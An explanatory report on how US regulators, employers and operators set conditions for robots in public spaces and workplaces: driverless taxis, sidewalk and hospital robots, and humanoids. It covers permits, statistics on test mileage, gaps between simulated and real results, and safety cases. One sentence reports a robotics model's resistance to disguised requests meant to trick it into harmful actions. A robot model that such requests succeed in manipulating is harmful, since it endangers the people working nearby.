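# Deploying robots in shared public spaces and workplaces: operating conditions, human supervision and suspension

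## The robots, the places they share and who decides

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. The first one in regular factory use handled hot metal castings at a General Motors plant in 1961. For decades after that, the basic rule was to keep people out of reach while the machine had power. Many robots now work without fences, including driverless taxis that carry paying passengers through city traffic, delivery robots that travel on sidewalks, and wheeled machines that share corridors with warehouse and hospital staff. A few two-legged robots have also begun to work alongside people.

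The people near robots have changed too. A worker beside a fenced robot arm had training and an employer responsible for the arm, but a pedestrian who meets a driverless car at a crosswalk has had no training and never agreed to the encounter. Someone else has to decide where the car may go, who watches it and when it must stop. In the United States, several bodies share that power, and what each can order depends a good deal on the kind of robot.

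### Four groups of robots

The figures below are round numbers for typical machines, and individual models vary widely. Kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared) gives a rough idea of how hard a robot can hit someone.

| Group | Typical mass and speed | Energy in one example | Who is exposed | Trained or asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | About 2,200 kg; up to 65 mph on freeways | 200,000 joules at 30 mph | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, road crews | Passengers choose to ride; the others have no say |
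| Sidewalk delivery robots | 30 to 150 kg; walking pace, some up to about 10 mph | 120 joules (75 kg at 4 mph) | Pedestrians, including children and wheelchair users | No |
| Wheeled robots and arms near employees | 100 kg to over a tonne with a load; 2 to 4 mph | 450 joules (500 kg at 3 mph) | Employees, contractors, visitors | Employees usually have training; visitors rarely do |
| Humanoids | 35 to 90 kg; 1 to 3 mph | 30 joules walking, about 500 in a fall (70 kg) | Mostly employees so far | As for other workplace robots |

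Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a taxi at 65 mph carries nearly five times as much as it does at 30 mph. For robots with little kinetic energy, that figure is a poor guide to the harm they can do. A sidewalk robot carries less energy than a jogger, and its more likely harms are tripping someone or blocking a wheelchair user's path. A slow half-tonne cart can crush a person against a wall, and a fixed arm can pin a hand to a table. A humanoid is most dangerous when it falls over, so cutting its power, the standard remedy for other machines, can make things worse.

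Driverless cars have the largest public exposure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Passengers were aboard for 32.3 million of them, so for nearly half the distance the only people exposed were outside the car. The same overview cites a University of California, Berkeley survey in which 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. Some of that gap is self-selection, since people who distrust the cars don't hail them, while pedestrians who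 distrust them have no equivalent way to opt out.

Sidewalk robots are a smaller business, though no longer a tiny one. Serve Robotics deployed its 2,000th robot in December 2025 and operates in 20 US cities (Serve Robotics, 2026). The Robot Report gives the company's delivery completion rate as 99.8%, or one failed delivery in 500, on routes that include sidewalks and intersections. This rate measures service, so a delivery would still count as complete if the robot forced pedestrians off the curb on the way.

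A hospital corridor can be both a workplace and a public place. In January 2026 Serve bought Diligent Robotics, the maker of Moxi, a robot that carries supplies around hospitals. S&P Global (2026) reports that Moxi is in more than 25 US hospital facilities. A hospital can train its nurses to work around the robot but can do little to train the patients' families who use the same corridors.

### Terms

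Most of the driverless-car terms below follow *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote in April 2026. The examples are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The stated conditions (places, road types, speeds, weather, hours) in which a robot is designed and allowed to operate | City streets at any hour, but not in snow |
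| Safety driver | A trained person in the vehicle who can take control at once during testing | An employee brakes when a test car misses a red light |
| Remote assistant | A person elsewhere who gives a robot information, advice or a new goal but does not drive it | A worker confirms that a car may pass a parked truck |
| Remote driver | A person elsewhere who steers, brakes or otherwise drives the vehicle in real time | A worker steers a stalled car to the curb |
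| Minimal risk condition | The stable, stopped state a robot is meant to reach when it cannot continue its task | A car with a failed sensor parks on the shoulder |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle's stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when a person drives or retrieves it | A car blocks a lane until a technician drives it away |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place | A file argues that a delivery robot can cross at signals in one district, with test results for each claim |
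| Restriction | An order that narrows where, when or in what numbers robots may operate, and leaves the rest of the permit in force | A regulator bars a fleet from freeways but not from city streets |
| Suspension | A temporary withdrawal of permission to operate | A company parks its whole driverless fleet until the regulator reinstates the permit |
| Recall | A formal notice that a product has a safety defect, with a remedy; for driverless cars the remedy is often a software update | An update changes how a taxi responds to traffic cones |
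| Dynamically stable robot | A robot that needs power and active control to stay upright | A two-legged humanoid falls when it loses power |

The definition of immobilization excludes a car that resumes by itself or after advice from a remote assistant, however long it held up traffic. The California State Assembly cites a San Francisco power outage in December 2025 as an example of immobilization. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the outage, but the Assembly also reports that they eventually completed their trips.

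### Five kinds of decision-maker

**The product-safety authority** regulates the design of the machine, wherever its owner uses it. For American cars this is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the vehicle safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own compliance or ask for an exemption. NHTSA can demand crash reports, investigate suspected defects and order recalls, but it does not license taxi services in particular cities. Companies filed 927 crash reports in the year before June 2026, by the Assembly's count. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation places comparable duties on makers of workplace robots.

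**The body that issues operating permits** regulates one company's use of the machine in one territory. Under the rules for commercial service, the California DMV can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit. Since April 2026, it can also limit a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. When cars from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

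**The workplace regulator and the employer** share responsibility for robots around staff. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect a site, cite hazards and fine the employer, but it has to ask a court to stop work over an imminent danger. The employer decides nearly everything else: which robot to buy, how fast it runs, which aisles it uses, who gets training and when to switch it off.

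A city may not have the power to allow or ban driverless cars. In San Francisco, the state alone decides whether driverless-car companies can operate, how many vehicles they run and where, according to *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy*, a page from the city's transport agency, SFMTA. The city cannot revoke or limit the permits. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to ask state leaders to let the city decide, Voice of San Diego reported in *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). However, the owner of an airport, mall or campus can usually set terms for entry, and sometimes that owner is the city.

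**The operating company** needs nobody's permission to be more cautious. It can act within minutes and across state lines to shrink its service area, change the software or take every vehicle out of service. It also has the most data and the most revenue to lose, which is the argument for giving the other four some power over it.

### One taxi in San Francisco

Suppose a Waymo taxi takes a passenger from central San Francisco to the city's airport. The car is an Ojai, a newer model in the company's fleet.

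Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Waymo has to certify that the car meets federal safety standards or show that NHTSA has exempted it. Waymo also has to state the car's operational design domain and notify local authorities in writing of the roads, days and hours of service, but those authorities have no vote on them.

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved the Ojai to operate on public roads without a driver. To carry paying passengers, Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which reviews how a company will protect the people inside, for example if a child gets in alone or a hostile stranger approaches the car. Waymo applied in January 2026, and the CPUC approved the application on August 14, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

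*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the CPUC letter that granted the approval, also shows a drawback of the division of labor. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars might block its buses and trolley tracks, and that local governments should have a say. CPUC staff rejected the protest without ruling on whether the concern about stalled cars was valid. They wrote that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. Both answers follow from the statute and the commission's earlier orders, but they left the transit agency to raise a practical question in two other proceedings.

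San Francisco cannot limit the number of Waymo cars downtown, but it has some control over them at San Francisco International Airport, which it owns. According to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*, the airport signed its own permit with Waymo, with three phases: tests with a human driver, driverless tests with Waymo and airport employees aboard, and then commercial service. The airport could also decide where the cars stop, and it started pickups and drop-offs at its Rental Car Center, a ride on the airport train away from the terminals.

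According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV, but the rules specify no penalty for it, according to the Assembly's overview.

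A single fault can involve several of these bodies. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. Waymo issued a product-safety recall in June. The DMV also imposed restrictions and corrective actions, but in November three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The DMV then barred the company from all California freeways starting November 11 but left city streets open, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. Paoletto reported that Waymo also chose to limit its freeway driving outside California, where the order had no force.

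A manufacturer must send the California DMV a copy of any federal defect report on the day it files the report. The state can immediately suspend affected vehicles if their driving system is under an open federal recall.

### A robot in a warehouse

A half-tonne wheeled robot that moves shelves in a warehouse usually needs no operating permit. The employer buys it, assesses the risks with the supplier, marks out the routes, trains the staff and turns it on, with no public notice or period for protests. OSHA may never inspect the robot unless someone complains or gets hurt.

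Technical standards mostly take the place of the permit, and they bind an employer only where a law or contract makes them binding. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) describes a patchwork of these standards. The main ones for industrial robots assume an arm in a defined work cell, another covers driverless industrial trucks and names autonomous mobile robots as an example, and the one for dynamically stable robots was still a working draft in January 2026. Sharif co-runs a company with a commercial interest in newer safety methods, which is a reason for some caution about the argument that existing standards are inadequate, though the gap for legged machines is real.

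The argument for lighter rules in workplaces is that the employer controls the site. A warehouse operator controls the floor, the lighting and who comes in, and can change any of them if the robot performs badly, whereas nobody has that control over a city street. The argument gets weaker as more of the people in the workplace are not under the employer's direction, as in a hospital.

The decisions tend to come in the same order, whoever makes them. Before a robot starts work, someone has to judge whether its test results hold in the place where it will operate, and then set conditions that suit a road, a sidewalk, a public building or a shop floor, with extra ones for a robot that can fall over. The next decisions are who supervises the robot, how many robots each person watches, and what everyone does when one fails. Once the robots are running, the difficult decisions are when to limit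 or suspend them and what proof should allow them to return.

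## Judging whether test results hold in the real environment

A test shows how one version of a robot behaved in the situations that came up during the test. A regulator or employer usually has to judge a later version that will work in a different place, around different people and for far more hours. Robots have failed in several ways when moved from testing to deployment.

Some faults occur only under a combination of circumstances that few tests would produce. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, a driverless-car company, hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly traces the crash to a rounding discrepancy too small to matter in itself. One of the car's diagnostic functions misclassified the discrepancy as an error in the car's position, the driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code at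 once, but a list of test scenarios would be very unlikely to include that fault.

Members of the public also do things that test staff don't. In 2023 activists immobilized driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Small changes to the equipment can matter too. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated set of tests for robot arms, the control programs were highly sensitive to the position of the robot's wrist camera, so a robot that tested well could perform worse if a technician remounts its camera slightly off its old position.

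Software updates also make test results harder to rely on. A record of several million miles may cover many software versions, though only the latest is in use. An update can fix only part of a fault, as when Waymo's cars entered another freeway work zone months after a recall. Even if nothing changes, a large fleet will encounter situations in a week that a few test cars would not encounter in years.

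### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a car causes some kind of harm at a steady rate of r events per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without an event is about e^(−rn). If a tester sees no events in n miles, r could still be above zero, but the tester can rule out any rate that would have made such a record unlikely, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 2.996, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

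California now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before an ordinary car can move up to a driverless permit. If a given type of event never happened in those miles, the tester can rule out rates above 3/50,000, or about one event per 16,700 miles. The table shows how often events could happen at this bound and some others in a hypothetical fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

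| Miles without an event | Highest rate not ruled out | What that rate means for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One per 16,700 miles | 18 a day |
| 1 million | One per 333,000 miles | About one a day |
| 10 million | One per 3.3 million miles | One every 11 days |
| 275 million | One per 92 million miles | One every 10 months |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a company that offers 50,000 miles without an event as proof of safety has not ruled out 18 events a day.

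Mileage can also be the wrong measure. A car that drives 50,000 miles might meet only 20 stopped school buses. Even if it handles all 20 correctly, its failure rate at school buses could still be as high as 14% (the 3/n shortcut, which is slightly off for small numbers, gives 15%). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 buses without a mistake. The number of encounters is far more useful than total mileage to a regulator worried about a particular hazard, and companies that record their drives should be able to supply it.

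The rule also holds only if the robot and its use stay the same. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on system reliability, states that the inference assumes an unchanged system, environment and pattern of driving. If this assumption is applied strictly, every software update resets n to zero. That seems too strict for a corrected street name on a map but about right for a new method of detecting pedestrians. A sensible compromise is to require the company to show, for each change, why the earlier miles still count.

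Events must also be independent of each other, and in a fleet they often aren't. Waymo's cars stopped together in the San Francisco power outage because they shared the same software and met the same dark traffic signals. An accurate count of stops per mile over the preceding month would not have revealed this risk. Waymo has since updated the cars to handle blackouts better.

### RAND's 275 million miles

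In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, they calculated how far cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they matched the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need twelve and a half years. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

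Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96 divided by the square root of 96 is 0.2). At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone could not prove the cars' safety before they went on sale.

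That distance is now within reach. Waymo's latest safety analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo accumulated those miles by carrying the public, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock's point in the RAND paper, which was about proof before release.

Passing 275 million miles doesn't settle the question of deaths either, because the calculation assumes there are none. The California State Assembly counts two deaths in the crashes that all driverless-car companies reported to the federal regulator between 2021 and June 2026. Companies have to report a crash whoever caused it. With two deaths, the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles.

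The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a poor benchmark for a new taxi on city streets because it includes rural highways, drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same kinds of road. Injuries are also a better measure than deaths because they are more common. In 2013 there were 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would have been enough to match the human rate. A large fleet has enough injury crashes to count them directly, which is why Waymo's published comparisons rely on them.

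### Disengagement counts

Crashes are rare in a small test fleet, so regulators looked for something more common to count. Until April 2026, California required companies with testing permits to report their miles and disengagements each year. A disengagement was when the automated mode shut off because it had detected a failure or because safety required the safety driver to take over immediately. The press and some of the companies ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

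The disengagement rate, which is how often a self-driving car's automated system is switched off during testing, is a poor way to compare companies. For example, company A might drive 100,000 miles in quiet suburbs and report 5 disengagements, or one per 20,000 miles. Company B might drive 100,000 miles downtown, tell its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and report 50. B looks ten times worse, although it tests in harder places and takes less risk with the people around its cars. B can improve its score by moving to the suburbs or, more worryingly, by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

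The disengagement count had another gap because it covered only vehicles under testing permits. Cars dropped out of the data when a company moved them into commercial service, which was also when they began to encounter the most people.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules says the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A company must now report each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably. Test fleets must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Measuring braking is sensible because rear-end collisions made up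 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022.

The braking measure is better than what it replaced because a sensor can record it and nobody has to interpret the driver's motives. The system-failure measure is more doubtful. Suppose a car mistakes a person in a costume for a signpost, every component works as designed, and the safety driver brakes. Whether that counts as a "degradation" is debatable, and the company initially decides. Industry commenters had asked for this measure to avoid reporting too many harmless events. Their concern was reasonable, but the definition may also exclude instructive takeovers.

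### Simulators and laboratories

A simulator can supply millions of miles of travel or thousands of grasps in a few days, including dangerous situations that nobody would stage with real people. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested how well simulated results hold in reality by running the same control software in a simulator and on a real machine. Most of them concern robot arms that move objects around a table, which can be tested cheaply and without hurting anyone.

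*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of simulated and real results. Hickok built a detailed simulation of a small 3D-printed arm and trained control programs in it without any data from the real arm. Hickok then ran five programs on the same 45 layouts of household objects, both in simulation and on the real arm. A language model directed one of the five programs and used another of the five for grasping.

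| Control program | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked the five models in the right order but overstated every model's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. Much of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than its simulated copy, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all 9 simulated attempts but in only 3 of the 9 real ones. A simulator has to match thousands of such details, and the ones that matter tend to show up only when someone runs the real robot.

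The setup also hid how long the robot took. Hickok's time limit for the language-model program counted only the seconds in which the arm was under control. While the model was computing, the simulator paused and the real arm held still. Attempts on the real arm took a median of 197 seconds in total, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. These pauses are harmless when the robot is handling a toy boat on a table, but in a shared space people keep moving while the model computes. Anyone reading a test report should therefore check whether the clock kept running during computation.

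Other studies disagree about whether simulation ranks programs in the same order as real-world tests. In RoboLab, the order of four programs matched their order in an independent set of real-world tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since four items fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only partial agreement. The program that did best in the real tests was also among the leaders in simulation, but several others changed places. Hickok also cites a study of five programs in which other researchers re-tested a well-known simulator against new trials. The simulator had earlier predicted real rankings, but it did so only weakly in the new trials. A simulator's good record with one robot in one room is therefore not enough reason to trust it elsewhere.

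In *RoboDojo*, Chen and colleagues tested programs in a standard scene and then varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects. The first eight programs they list lost between 67% and 93% of their scores. Those programs were weak to begin with, and newer systems have since overtaken them, so their actual scores no longer matter much. The size of the drop matters more, because the same kinds of changes occur whenever a robot moves from one building to another.

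Newer systems have the same problem, but less severely. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) tested three systems, one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 30 attempts at each task in simulation and 30 in reality. Results were generally lower in reality, although the GPT-6 Astra system did better there in one category.

Simulation is still useful if testers correct for how much it overstates real performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes running many simulated trials, repeating a small number of them on the real robot, and using the differences between the pairs to adjust the overall result. As a simplified example, suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. On 50 layouts that the testers also try with the real robot, it succeeds 92% of the time in simulation and 78% in reality. The simulator overstates success by 14 points,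 so the corrected estimate is 76%, with a margin of error that depends mostly on the 50 real trials. A driverless-car company could do the same by replaying recorded drives in its simulator and checking whether the simulated car does what the real one did. The correction works only for the conditions in the sample, so if the 50 layouts contain no children, the adjusted figure doesn't show how well the robot performs around them.

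All of this work compares a simulator with a laboratory or a tidy test bench. Workplaces are even less like the simulator, with shift changes, dust and people in a hurry, and published comparisons of laboratory and workplace results are much harder to find. Companies have the data, since they know how their robots performed in acceptance tests and six months later. An employer buying a robot can ask for both sets of results.

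### A humanoid with a 96% success rate

On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. The most widely repeated figure from the launch was a 96% success rate in a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, which the companies call a proof of concept. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apollo 2 humanoids picking loose metal brackets out of a bin and placing them in set containers on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robots' arms and hands while another model kept track of the overall job.

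How good a 96% success rate is on a factory floor depends on the pace of work. Google had not published the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). For a realistic speed, one comparison is a trial at a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, where a wheeled humanoid moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours with a success rate above 90%, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026).

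At 60 picks an hour, a robot makes 480 picks in an eight-hour shift. A 4% failure rate then gives about 19 failures per shift, or one every 25 minutes. Ten such robots would produce about 190. Reducing this to one failure per robot per shift would require a 99.8% success rate. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket and a kit holds ten, only about two-thirds of the kits will come out right without help. Someone standing next to the robot will have to notice and fix the rest.

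The missing number of attempts also matters, because it would affect how a plant manager staffs a shift. If the 96% came from 48 successes in 50 tries, the 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 99%, or 5 to 65 failures a shift. With 480 successes in 500 tries, the range narrows to between 12 and 29 failures.

The model's 96% success rate in the factory was higher than some of its results on everyday tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, lists 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't measure the gap between laboratory and factory. But they suggest that a narrow job in a controlled place can be easier than a loosely defined one in a laboratory, and that nobody should assume the 96% applies to a different job in the same plant.

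Like Serve's delivery completion rate, a high score here doesn't measure safety. A robot can hit a colleague in the face with its elbow and still complete the task, and a failure such as dropping a bracket back in the bin harms no one. Task success might even rise as safety falls, because a robot that slows down whenever someone is near will miss more deadlines. Chen and colleagues saw a related problem in simulation, where programs that had failed to line up a key often tried to insert it anyway. If the robot were holding a heavier tool and someone's hand were in the way, the attempted insertion would cause the harm.

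To measure safety, testers would have to record each contact with a person and its force, how close the robot came to people, how quickly it stopped, and what it dropped or knocked over. The rule of three applies here as well. One shift without any contact rules out only an average above three contacts per shift. To rule out an average above one contact a year, at 250 shifts a year, an employer needs 750 shifts without contact, or three years of work by one robot. Engineers therefore assign protection from collisions to separate safety-rated functions, whose reliability they can demonstrate part by part, rather than to the software that does the task. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a feature that makes the company's robots stop work when a person enters their area, and adds that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

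Google published a safety score alongside the launch, but for a different model. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to trick it into harmful actions with requests disguised as ordinary ones, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. This score is useful for judging the risk that someone will misuse the robot, but not the risk that Apollo 2 will hit a worker by accident.

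### Safety cases

No single measure, such as incident-free miles, disengagements, success rate in simulation or picks per hour, is enough to judge whether test results will hold in the real environment. The usual way to combine them is a safety case, which starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and supports each with evidence. Part of a safety case for the claim that a delivery robot can safely cross at signals in one district might look like this.

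| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognizes a walk signal | 5,000 recorded signals, with its errors listed | All the recordings date from dry days |
| It finishes crossing before the light changes | Timed crossings with a full load, uphill and in rain | The city shortens the signals |
| If it stalls in the road, someone removes it within five minutes | Drills at different times of day | The drills used more staff than a normal night shift has |

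The argument is the reasoning that connects the table's columns, and it has to show why these three claims are enough. A reader may well notice that they aren't, because nothing in the table covers a driver who turns on red and doesn't see a robot that is only as tall as the car's headlights.

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organization UL first published in 2020, is the best-known guide to writing such a case for an autonomous product. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. The company must also choose measurements that would show if one of its claims proves false once the robot is in service. In the example, one such measurement could be the share of crossings in which the light changed before the robot reached the curb. This requirement is the standard's most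 useful answer to the problem of testing, because it treats test results as predictions that must be checked in service.

One objection to safety cases is that the company seeking the permit writes them. It chooses the claims, runs the tests and decides which results to include, and its engineers set out to show that the robot is safe rather than to find out whether it is. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that the people preparing it had assumed throughout that the aircraft was safe.

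It is reasonable for the company to write the safety case, because nobody outside it knows the system well enough, and if a regulator wrote a fixed test instead, companies would train their robots to pass it. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessor, which helps, but an assessor whom the company chooses and pays has reasons to agree with it. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser.

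California's rules are weaker than the standard on this point. The DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case, not the full case. A company must state which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports its claims, but it doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which staff called potentially "highly technical and voluminous". The department doesn't require a particular standard because, it says, no single one covers automated driving. It can ask for more information about particular incidents later.

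A licensing department with few specialists would understandably not want ten thousand pages, but a summary written by the applicant is the part of a safety case where weak evidence is easiest to hide. As a workable compromise, the department could choose two or three claims after the description arrives, without having told the company which ones, and ask for all the evidence behind them, including failed tests. The department would then have to read only a small part of the file, though the company would have to keep all of it in order.

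### Questions to ask about a test report

A city official or warehouse manager can ask most of these questions without technical training, and a company with a good test program should be able to answer them within a few days.

- Which version of the software and hardware did you test, and what have you changed since?
- How many miles, picks or encounters lie behind each figure, and what is the highest failure rate that you can't rule out?
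- What will our site have that the test site didn't? (Ask about children, rain, night work, glare, crowds and people who want to annoy the robot.)
- Which results came from a simulator, and how many of those trials did you repeat on the real robot?
- What counted as a failure? Would you have recorded a near miss, or a light knock to someone's arm?
- How often did staff step in, reset the scene or stop the clock?
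- At the number of robots you want to run here, how many failures a day does your result imply, and who will deal with them?
- What could stop or confuse all of the robots at the same moment?
- Who outside the company has seen the raw results, including the bad ones?

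## Setting operating conditions on public roads

A permit for a driverless car has to state the conditions to which the company's test results apply, and the company drafts those conditions itself. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8, the deployment rules of April 2026, requires a company to describe its operational design domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also list conditions in which the cars are unreliable, such as heavy snow, and explain how a car detects bad weather and responds to it. Once the department approves the application, the company's description sets the legal limits on the cars' operation.

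The rules leave the engineering to the company. The table gives common ways to build each limit into software.

| Limit | How software can enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The route planner uses only approved streets, and the app refuses trips that end elsewhere | A street closure leaves no permitted way out |
| Road type | Each stretch of road on the map has a class, and the planner avoids the barred ones | The map gives a ramp the wrong class |
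| Speed | The driving system caps the car's speed and avoids roads with faster traffic | A slow car becomes a hazard when traffic speeds up |
| Weather | Sensors and forecasts trigger a pause for the fleet or tell one car to pull over | Ice forms between forecasts |
| Hours | The dispatch system stops assigning trips early enough for cars to return | A trip runs late |
| Fleet size | The dispatch system counts active cars and keeps the rest in the depot | The regulator has only the company's count |

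Area and road type are the easiest limits to enforce because they rarely change during a trip. Weather limits are harder because conditions can change along the way. If a car is banned from driving in snow and snow starts to settle while it is carrying a passenger, it has to keep driving until it can stop somewhere safe, rather than switch itself off in the middle of the road. California therefore requires a description of how the car behaves outside its domain, as well as the certificate that it can't operate there.

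An approved domain can be very broad. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the utilities commission, describes the domain that the DMV approved in November 2025. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes all rain and fog, and excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road. In most of California, the only limit a resident would notice is the boundary of the approved area.

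Waymo also reserves the right to tighten these limits for some or all of its cars, at certain times of day or around certain road features. This is sensible, since a company can react to a storm faster than a licensing department can. But it means the permit shows only the outer limits, so a city official can't tell from it where the cars will actually drive on a given night.

A domain also gives little information about temporary hazards inside it. Checking only the road type would not have stopped the Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones in 2026, because they were on an approved type of road.

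### California's three phases

Before April 2026, California set no minimum mileage for moving from one permit to the next. The California DMV had no figure in mind when it began rewriting the rules, and in an earlier draft it asked the public what "X number of miles" should be. The final rules set different mileage thresholds for three classes of vehicle, including low-speed vehicles, which have a top speed above 20 mph and no higher than 25 mph, and heavy trucks, which have a maximum loaded weight of 10,001 pounds or more and mainly carry goods.

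| Miles in autonomous mode | Low-speed vehicle | Light vehicle | Heavy truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Total before driverless deployment | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000, at least 200,000 of them in California |
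| To expand an existing driverless permit | 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California |

The California DMV announcement omits the low-speed class. The California State Assembly overview implies that a light vehicle needs only one set of 50,000 miles before deployment, but the regulation requires a second set without a driver. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives the same totals as the regulation for light vehicles and trucks.

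The first stage is **testing with a safety driver**, which requires a permit. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7, which covers testing, a company must already have tested its vehicles in controlled conditions that imitate each intended domain as closely as practicable. It must also have $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. It may carry members of the public but not charge them. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies held this permit in mid-2026, down from a peak of 58.

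**Driverless testing** requires the first set of miles and a report on the vehicles' performance, including system failures, crashes and hard braking. The company must also keep its safety-driver permit and tell local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles. Only six companies had received a driverless testing permit by mid-2026.

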